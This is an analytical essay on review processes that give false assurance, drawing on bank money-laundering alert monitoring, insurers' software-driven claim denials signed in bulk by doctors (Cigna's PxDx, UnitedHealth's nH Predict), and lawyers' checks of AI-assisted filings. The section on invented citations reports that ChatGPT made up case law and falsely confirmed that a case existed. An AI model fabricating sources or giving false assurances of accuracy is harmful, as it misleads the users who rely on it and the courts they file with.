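Banks have a duty to know their customers and to report suspected money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. American banks report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that gives investigators access to the reports. A fixed rule requires banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals split large deposits to stay below that threshold, so since 1996 a broader standard has also required banks to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. According to Előd Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006),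 the word “suspicious” is deliberately vague. This leaves criminals without a clear limit to stay under and forces banks to keep learning how laundering works.

### From suspicion to a queue

Software needs definite rules, so banks write scenarios, each describing a pattern that might indicate crime. In *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, Furst gives the example of a rule that flags transactions between $9,500 and $9,999 within a set period. In this example, the rule flags ten transactions, one of which is suspicious.

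*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) draws on 63 interviews to describe how banks review alerts. Each alert enters a queue, where a junior analyst closes it or passes it to more experienced colleagues. Those colleagues can close it, ask for a new check on the customer, or send a report to the authorities. Banks often staff the junior levels with new graduates in offshore offices. One former analyst compared the work to "drinking from a fire hose" and said that managers focused on "volume and throughput".

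Under that pressure, an analyst may stop asking whether the bank should suspect a customer and ask only whether there is a good enough reason to close the alert. In doubtful cases, the two questions have different answers. If a shop's cash deposits rise by a third, an analyst with only a few minutes can write "consistent with retail business" and will nearly always be right. But the analyst can write this without having thought about the case, just as a doctor can write "will monitor".

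Analysts also seldom learn which closures were mistakes. Fraud victims phone the bank, but as one investigator told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card".

Many scenarios are also designed to do something harder than the duty requires. Under international standards, banks are meant to check whether payments fit what they know about the customer. Redhead found that most banks instead look for patterns of crime, although nobody at the bank knows for certain what laundering looks like and a scheme may run through several banks. American banks may share information with each other to fill the gaps, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million reports counted in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) mention such sharing.

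Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50–60% of the alerts raised by branch and other front-office staff became reports, a far higher share than for software alerts. The comparison is biased toward staff because they raise only cases that already seem suspicious to them, while the software also has to cover customers nobody has noticed. But several police officers and regulators also considered the reports that began with staff more valuable because they contained more detail.

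### How many alerts lead anywhere

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking industry group, found that 19 American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. Dividing reports by alerts gives 4%, but this only approximates the share of alerts that led to a report, because staff tips also produce reports and one report can cover several alerts. Redhead's interviewees mostly put the share at 2–10%. Redhead also cites a survey by the consultancy EY that found a share of 14% in retail banking but 0.2% in capital markets.

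Investigators followed up a median of 4% of reports from the surveyed banks that tracked follow-ups. Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly 600 alerts for every follow-up. However, investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so follow-ups understate how many reports they use. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that about 10% of reports in Europe had immediate investigative value. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study put the share at 1–2%.

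FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the criminal investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report of some kind. This figure does not measure the share of reports that investigators use. FinCEN also lists about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that included subjects of FBI investigations in five crime programmes. These were about 0.4% of the year's total, although other agencies use the reports too.

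Far fewer investigations also begin with a report than use one. Only 11.7% of the IRS investigations began with one. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an attack on the system from the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) argues that the reports mostly help once investigators already have a suspect. The argument is reasonable, but the title exaggerates it. The 275 is an estimate for one agency and covers only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, while most of the 28.7 million are routine reports of large cash transactions.

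Nobody can give a full count of the outcomes of reports to FinCEN. Money Laundering News, a legal blog, quotes a finding by the GAO, Congress's auditor, that FinCEN cannot connect searches of its reports to case outcomes. In February 2024 the GAO was still calling for a consistent way to track them.

People in the industry often say that 90–95% of alerts are false positives. Furst credits the figure to the consultancy PwC without naming the report. The source may be a September 2010 PwC paper on monitoring systems. Redhead lists that paper, along with later work by EY, Bain and McKinsey, among the sources for a wider range of 70–95%. Redhead's interviewees mostly said 80–90%, but they may have been repeating the same reports. The Bank Policy Institute's count at least supports the figure's general size.

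The percentage measures how often analysts agree with the software, which is a bigger problem than where the figure came from. A "false positive" here is an alert that an analyst found neither unusual nor suspicious. An alert about a real launderer counts as a false positive if the analyst wrongly closes it, and an alert about an innocent customer counts as a success if the bank reports the customer to be safe. The figure is therefore not the positive predictive value, which would require finding out which customers were laundering money.

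### How higher fines can make reports less informative

Takáts's model explains why a bank might report customers it hardly suspects. It contains a bank, a government and one transaction. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it receives an imperfect signal of whether the money is criminal. It then decides whether to report. From a report, the government learns only that the bank considers the transaction suspicious, not how suspicious. The government decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank only if it proves laundering that the bank did not report. The only burden of a needless report on the bank is the work of filing it.

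Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Then 108 transactions look suspicious, and nine of them are laundering. The other 892 look innocent, but one of them is laundering. Monitoring costs $10 per transaction and filing a report costs $50. In the model, the government investigates in proportion to the chance of finding laundering. Suppose it uncovers 74% of the laundering among reported transactions, but only 1% among unreported ones.

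Let *q* be the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering, *I* the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing. The bank saves money by reporting the innocent-looking transaction if

*qIF* > *c*.

Here *q* is 1 in 892 and *I* is 1%, so the bank reports everything once the fine exceeds about $4.5 million. If the fine is below about $170,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. Between those amounts, the bank monitors and reports only what looks suspicious.

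| For every 1,000 transactions | No fine | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0 | 108 | 1,000 |
| Laundering among the reports | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | – | 8.3% | 1% |
| Laundering prosecuted | 0.9 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports all ten cases of laundering, but the government learns nothing from the reports about where to look. It therefore investigates every transaction lightly, with about a 9% chance of uncovering any laundering. The bank has formally met its duty to report, but most of the launderers escape.

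Takáts recommends lower fines and, if necessary, a fee for each report. In the model, fines should even fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate harder, which by itself increases the bank's risk of being caught.

The extreme result depends on reports that contain nothing except the word "suspicious". Real reports include names and a written account, and agencies searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. A million irrelevant reports in the database do little to hinder a detective who searches for a suspect by name. They do more harm when investigators are looking for a crime they do not yet know about. The IRS figures, in which many investigations involve a report but few start from one, could reflect this difference, though investigators may simply have better sources of new cases.

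### Whether banks file defensively

Takáts tested the model against American data. The fines FinCEN imposed for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed annually grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

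FinCEN, too, warned in 2005 that banks increasingly believed they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Needless reports can also harm the people they name. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

FinCEN's warning is good evidence that defensive filing occurred. The fall in prosecutions is weaker evidence that defensive filing did damage, because investigators may have changed their priorities after the September 2001 terrorist attacks. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, which is hard to check.

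Italian evidence suggests otherwise. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

Both findings could be right. In the model, pressure improves reporting until the expected fine becomes too large, and the Italian banks may not have reached that point. Inspectors can also read a bank's files and criticise careless reports, which a fine for missed laundering does not punish.

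### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank had the opposite problem, with automated monitoring that covered only a small part of its business. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty in the United States to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires these reports, and to conspiring to launder money.

According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank deliberately excluded all domestic automated clearing house payments (electronic transfers between bank accounts) from monitoring. It also excluded most cheque activity and many other types of transaction. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions made up 74% of the total by value, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*, so those the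 bank did monitor were larger on average.

Most of the $18.3 trillion was presumably legitimate. But three laundering networks, one of them helped by five of the bank's employees, moved more than $670 million through its accounts, according to *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*, Rev's transcript of the attorney general's announcement.

TD Bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and 2022, although it knew of gaps and had introduced new products. IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes the monitoring programme as "effectively static" and says the bank postponed and cancelled improvements to hold down costs. FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied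 the other allegations (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

This was false assurance because the usual measures of a monitoring system cover only the transactions that enter it. Analysts could have closed every alert on time and found a high share worth reporting, and those figures would have been accurate, but only for the monitored 8%. An outsider who took the system's existence as evidence of compliance would have been badly wrong. The bank's executives had less excuse for being misled, since they had been warned about the gaps.

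An auditor could have exposed the problem by counting the transactions of each type in the bank's accounts and comparing the totals with the number that reached the monitoring software. This check requires no knowledge of how criminals launder money and no judgment about whether a particular payment was suspicious.

The bank agreed to a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion, along with probation and outside monitors. Takáts's model supports some penalty here, because without one a bank has every reason to save money on monitoring. The model also suggests that it matters what the fine is for, since a bank can avoid fines for missed reports by reporting everyone, but must monitor cheques to avoid a fine for leaving cheques out of its monitoring.

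So far, the penalty does not seem to have caused a surge in defensive reports. American institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, which began nine days before the plea. Filings had risen by about the same amount the previous year.

### What rule makers have changed

American regulators have recently tried to reduce the paperwork. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports. One answer, reproduced by the credit union regulator NCUA (2025), states that institutions do not have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN had previously encouraged them to document such decisions. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, the Treasury official John Hurley had acknowledged banks' complaint that the documentation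 expected of them was "increasingly onerous".

Dropping the explanation for decisions not to file could discourage defensive filing, because it raises the fine at which a bank reports everything. In the earlier example, a report costs $50 to file and that fine is about $4.5 million. If explaining a decision not to file costs $40, reporting costs only $10 more than not reporting, and the fine falls to about $0.9 million.

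But the explanation also helps a reviewer see why an analyst closed an alert. Banks can keep a brief note. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* quotes FinCEN's advice that any documentation need not exceed what the institution's own policies require. A blind second review of a random sample of closed alerts would reveal more than a stock phrase in every file would.

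FinCEN proposed a larger reform on 7 April 2026 but has not made it final. The new requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes would take effect 12 months after a final rule, according to K2 Integrity (2026). FinCEN (2026) wants programmes to concentrate on effectiveness rather than "mere technical compliance". Once a bank has properly established a programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. It focuses on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

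Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reports a debate about whether the reform will make supervision smarter or weaker. TD Bank's gap would surely qualify as systemic. The case is harder if a bank leaves one minor type of payment unmonitored and launderers discover the gap. Regulators who wait until such a gap is serious may act too late, but if they punish every small omission, banks will go back to protecting themselves with paperwork. Regulators could be strict about which payments banks monitor, because that is easy to measure, and more tolerant of individual decisions to close an alert.

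Other changes concern what banks know about their customers. In September 2026 regulators confirmed that banks may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, as long as they do not reveal that a report exists. An analyst who gets an answer has less need to guess or to report just in case. In August, however, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from telling the government who owns them, which may leave banks more dependent on what customers tell them. In November FinCEN proposed revising the rules on customer checks, and the FDIC (2026), which supervises many banks, welcomed the proposal.

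The European Union is centralising supervision through its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which began work in 2025. Under laws adopted in 2024, a common set of rules is due to apply from July 2027, and the authority is due to supervise some of the riskiest institutions directly from 2028.

### Why banks keep the software

Banks and regulators defend automated monitoring mainly because staff could not read every transaction. According to the International Compliance Association, TD Bank left about 14.6 billion transactions unmonitored in a little over six years. Reading each one for ten seconds would have taken about 3,600 people working full time, and ten seconds is rarely enough to notice anything suspicious. Software can also add up one customer's deposits at several branches, when each teller sees only one of those deposits.

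A bank could not rely on its staff alone either, as the five TD Bank employees show. Investigators value what the system produces, despite the wasted reports. Guy Ficco, the head of criminal investigation at the IRS, calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right".

Many banks hope that machine learning will reduce useless alerts. The software company FICO claims that one client had 57% fewer false positives with its model, which still flagged every case the bank had reported in the historical data. This is a seller's account of one customer, and independent results are scarce. The test also uses the bank's past reports as the correct answers, so a model could score perfectly while missing every launderer the bank missed.

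A fairer trial would run the new model alongside the old scenarios without acting on its alerts. Experienced investigators would then review a sample of customers without knowing which system, if either, had flagged them. The sample should include some customers whom neither system flagged, because otherwise the trial could not find cases that both miss. Laundering is rare, so the sample would have to be large or concentrate on riskier accounts. Even good investigators would be unsure about some customers.

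A better model would still have only one bank's data. Redhead therefore favours monitoring payments across banks, preferably under public leadership. That could reveal networks that no single bank can see, but it would also let the authorities see many more innocent people's payments.

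## Doctors' sign-off on automated insurance denials

In American health insurance, software can reject a claim and leave a doctor only to sign the denial, whereas a bank analyst who closes an alert too quickly has at least made the decision. The doctor's signature then gives false assurance, because patients and regulators take it as evidence that a doctor considered the case.

### Why a doctor has to decide

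Health insurers generally pay only for care that is medically necessary. That standard has to be applied case by case, because a blood test that is pointless for one patient may be essential for another. The insurer also saves money whenever it finds a treatment unnecessary. Many states therefore require a doctor to make that finding, since a doctor can understand the medical file and has a licence to lose. California has long required that denials on these grounds come from a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues. Insurance contracts often contain a similar promise.

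California's restriction applies only to denials, so software may approve care by itself. Requiring a doctor's review makes denials expensive. Former insurance executives told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer) reviewed it. Paying for a cheap test cost less, so the requirement protected patients with small claims even when no doctor saw their files.

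### How PxDx made denials cheap

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for more than a decade. After treating a patient, a doctor sends the insurer one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of conditions that justify the procedure. Cigna pays automatically if it is, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director for denial.

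ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's medical directors signed automated denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

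At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would allow less than ten seconds for each even for a doctor who did nothing else.

Cigna's plans for a nervous system test in 2014 show why it wanted to avoid such reviews. It was paying for every test without looking at the file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added it. If a proper review cost a few hundred dollars, having doctors consider these claims would have cost Cigna more than the denials saved.

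Muney defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and argued that reviewing each by hand would make medicine more expensive. Some of the tests it blocks are probably useless, and everyone who pays premiums bears their cost. That is an argument for changing the requirement that a doctor decide, but it doesn't justify only appearing to meet it.

### Cigna's reply

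Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx is simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and have no incentive to deny them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) added that these denials make up less than 1% of its claims and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for them.

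Much of Cigna's account is compatible with the reporting. If PxDx pays 94% of claims and doctors deny the rest, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims checked. The system could quickly pay nearly all of them while doctors still signed 300,000 denials they had not decided themselves. The two accounts conflict mainly over whether medical directors review the mismatches, and Cigna has not publicly explained how they could do so in 1.2 seconds.

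Cigna also compares PxDx to Medicare's automatic check, which rejects wrongly coded claims without involving a doctor but, according to ProPublica, does not reject claims on medical grounds. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. That admission matters more than what Cigna calls the software, because its contracts reserve decisions about medical necessity for a doctor.

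### The "pushes the button" ruling

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that their plans promised a decision "by a Medical Director" and that the PxDx software had made the decisions instead. Cigna replied that the patients themselves described doctors using the software to deny claims, and that doctors had therefore made the decisions.

On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He wrote that Cigna was reading the plan as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, even if the law required deference to Cigna's interpretation. He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California's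 law on who may deny care.

The ruling settles what the promise means, at least in this case, but it does not establish what Cigna did. Cigna had asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial, so he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. He also ruled against the patients on several points. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients, including the lead plaintiff, and the patients offered no evidence in reply. He dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to amend those claims.

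By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and its witnesses were also testifying in a similar case in Connecticut. The parties proposed a schedule that gave them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed on behalf of other patients.

### A predicted length of stay

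The case against UnitedHealth is harder to judge because its software makes a useful prediction and because the software's disputed influence comes before the doctor signs. An older patient may need weeks in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long the patient will need, by comparing the patient with earlier ones. A care coordinator can use the estimate to plan the patient's return home. The insurer can also decide to stop paying, and the patient then has to leave, pay or appeal.

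Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he received physical therapy in early July and that it did not cover his care after denying coverage. It denies nearly all of the estate's allegations about the reasons for that decision.

In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), where each side summarized its case for the court, the patients allege that UnitedHealth forced its nurses and doctors to follow the tool's prediction precisely. The company answers that physician medical directors made the decisions. Its health services arm, Optum, told Becker's Hospital Review that the tool is a guide for planning recovery.

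| Question | Patients' allegation | UnitedHealth's position | Court's finding so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the prediction use? | Mainly demographic information | Cognition, mobility and daily activities | None |
| Where did naviHealth use it? | Several kinds of care after hospital | Nursing facilities only | Nursing facilities only, on the evidence so far |
| Who decided to end coverage? | The software, which staff had to follow | Physician medical directors | None |

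Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a separate lawsuit over the same tool, also asserts that the company's medical directors decided each case individually.

Even if a medical director read every file and signed every denial, the prediction could still have shaped the outcome. Suppose a coordinator sends the doctor each patient's file as the predicted discharge date approaches. The doctor sees a patient who is improving and could perhaps manage at home, and agrees to end coverage. Without the prediction, the doctor might have received the same file ten days later. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day stay, that would be a margin of less than five hours.

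Comparing the dates on which coverage ended with the predicted dates would help settle the matter. If the tool is any good, the two should often be close, so the informative cases are patients who recovered much more slowly than it predicted, perhaps because of an infection. If their coverage still ended on the predicted date, the prediction probably determined when it ended. The company's account would look much stronger if doctors usually extended coverage for these patients.

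### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the patients' seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. These patients can sue over the software only because the insurer had promised them a human decision, while the patients suing Cigna can also rely on California's law.

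UnitedHealth then asked to limit the evidence the two sides had to exchange, at first, to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required documents going back to January 2017, more than two years before the company says it began using the tool, so that the patients could compare its practices before and after. The documents cover the tool's design aims, including whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. The company also had to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors involved, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool.

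UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code, underlying data or medical guidelines behind nH Predict. The code could show how the tool arrives at 17 days, but the staff records are more likely to show what happened to a coordinator who thought a patient needed 25, so the patients lose less than it might seem.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the company may have changed other policies at the same time, and a higher rate does not show who made the decisions or how many were wrong. Elkins left open whether the tool made any coverage decisions.

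In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). The company wanted to argue that patients cannot recover part of a price that regulators had approved. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients objected that this defence came too late. Two senators have also demanded records from the three largest private Medicare insurers about their use of AI to deny such care, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines*.

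### Why successful appeals do not give an error rate

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. That figure can't be treated as the tool's overall error rate, as many readers have done, because people who appeal are unusual. They may have stronger cases, more money at stake or a determined relative. The complaint against Cigna alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Cigna's own estimate of the appeal rate for PxDx denials, in a document ProPublica obtained, was 5%.

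Across private Medicare plans in 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials that were appealed, according to the health research group KFF. Out of every 1,000 denials, 117 were appealed and about 96 of those were reversed. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 883 denials were wrong. If none were, about 10% of all denials were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share was more than 80%.

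A reversal is also an imperfect sign of error. The insurer may have denied a claim reasonably based on the records it had, then paid when the doctor sent a missing test result. An appeal can also wrongly uphold a denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, another of its medical directors upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, but the denial would have counted as correct if van Terheyden had stopped after the first appeal.

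To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed.

### What the newer laws require

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a competent licensed professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer may not base a decision solely on data about groups of patients. The Act covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer probably could not avoid it by arguing that its program merely sorts codes.

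Other states have followed. A 2025 Texas law prohibits automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. They also generally cannot apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and those employers cover most Americans with insurance through a job.

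Federal rules in force since 2024 require private Medicare plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Officials explained that year that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone. This guidance does not settle the dispute in the UnitedHealth case, because the company says that a doctor always decides.

In January 2026, Medicare itself began a six-state trial of similar tools, in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain services. Clinicians must review any refusal, but the companies that employ them earn a share of the spending that refusals prevent.

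### Whether requiring a human works

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that such requirements protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Research suggests they often cannot. People defer to software when it is wrong (automation bias), and they also overrule it when it is right, as most of the bail judges did. Green also objects that having a human in the process makes a bad system look acceptable, so institutions adopt software they could not otherwise defend.

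PxDx, as ProPublica describes it, fits the second objection better than the first. The process gave the doctors no file to check, so they had no chance to catch errors. Green would require institutions to provide evidence in advance that the software is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. An insurer would then have to test its reviewers before relying on them, whereas most current laws only require it to employ them.

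Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases, including aviation accidents, in which a human operator took the blame for the failure of a system he or she barely controlled. The operator absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the system and its makers instead of the person. Cigna's medical directors are in a similar position in some respects. Their names were on the letters and later in the press, but other people had designed the list, the batches and the scorecards that tracked how many cases each director had cleared.

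The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot in an emergency has seconds to understand a failing machine, while a medical director has months to notice that he or she is signing thousands of denials unread, and could refuse. The patients have also sued the companies rather than the doctors. So far the signature has mainly helped insurers defend themselves by letting them argue that a human decided. A writer at Public Citizen compared the doctors' sign-off to lawyers' bulk approval of debt-collection letters.

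Green argues persuasively that a signature does little to protect patients on the day of the denial. But abolishing the sign-off requirement would be a mistake, because both lawsuits depend on a contract or state law that requires a human to decide. When a check is really about coding, an insurer could more honestly send an automatic rejection stating that no doctor has reviewed the claim and explaining how to correct it. Patients would then know that an appeal might be the first time anyone looked at their case.

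### Signs of real review

Time per case is the easiest thing to check, but it is more reliable for ruling out a review than for proving one. Nobody can consider a medical file in 1.2 seconds. An average of six minutes would be more reassuring, but it could combine a few long reviews with hundreds of instant ones, so an auditor needs the times for individual cases. Even a long time on one case doesn't prove a review, because doctors can leave a file open while they do something else.

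The insurer's access logs would show which parts of the file the doctor opened, if any. These logs are useful because the records system produces them separately from the sign-off. If a denial refers to the patient's medical history but the doctor who signed it never opened that history, this is strong evidence of false assurance.

How often doctors disagree with the software is more informative but harder to interpret. Suppose a doctor signs all 1,000 denials that the software proposes. If 5% of them were wrong, the doctor missed about 50. If only one in 1,000 is wrong on average, there is a 37% chance that the batch contained no errors. An insurer could distinguish these cases by adding test files to the queue, such as 50 claims marked for denial that independent doctors agree it should pay, and counting how many the doctor catches. It would have to remove the test files before sending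 any letters. A doctor who catches 45 of the 50 is reviewing the files, even if he or she rarely rejects the software's other proposals.

Reviewers also need freedom from targets. Cigna's doctors may have an incentive to work quickly even if, as the company insists, they have none to deny claims. Where denying a claim takes one click and approving it means opening a file, pressure for speed favours denial. A coordinator whose manager measures patients' stays against a prediction faces similar pressure. Regulators could request scorecards, bonus rules and disciplinary records, as the Minnesota court did, and check whether doctors who more often disagreed with the software received worse evaluations or fewer cases.

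## Checks built into lawyers' research and filing tools

An American lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, he or she believes existing law supports its arguments. The Delaware judge Lori Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that lawyers cannot discharge this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". Lawyers can still sign without checking, as insurance doctors did when they approved denials in batches. But opposing lawyers read court filings and have an incentive to look for mistakes, so a lawyer's careless signature is more likely to be discovered than a doctor's.

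### Which duties software can check

Lawyers must be competent, be honest with the court (the duty of candour), keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and supervise the people who work for them. Software can check compliance with part of each duty.

| Duty | What software can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Whether a deadline is right | Whether filing the motion will help the client |
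| Candour | Whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Confidentiality | Whether someone is uploading a file to an unapproved website | Whether the client's interests justify sharing it |
| Conflicts of interest | Whether a new client's name matches a current client's opponent | Whether the firm can represent both fairly if they consent |
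| Supervision | Whether a senior lawyer opened and approved a draft | Whether the review was good enough |

Deadlines are the easiest thing for these tools to check. A defendant in a US federal court normally has 21 days to answer a complaint, not counting the day of service, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next working day. For a defendant served on Friday 4 December 2026, the 21 days end on Christmas Day, so the answer is due on Monday 28 December. A program will calculate this correctly every time if someone enters the right information. If the defendant had agreed to waive formal service, the period would usually be 60 days, but if someone had entered formal service by mistake, the program would calculate the wrong deadline without warning.

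A conflict check is mostly a search for names. It can find that a prospective client is suing an existing one, but may miss a client's subsidiary that has a different name. After a match, a lawyer still has to decide whether the firm could serve both clients properly and whether the clients understand the risks well enough to consent. Some conflicts are so serious that the firm cannot represent both clients even if they consent.

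### Invented citations

In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Their brief cited several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its false confirmation. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they kept defending the cases after the airline pointed out that the cases did not exist.

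Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting similar decisions in April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two-thirds were American as of October (Vaquill AI, 2026), partly because American court records are easier to search. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

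The numbers now seem to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. In June, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) had reported that filings with invented citations were growing steadily. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. The latest figure will probably rise as he finds more decisions, and because courts take time to rule, a change in the number of decisions may reflect what lawyers were doing months earlier.

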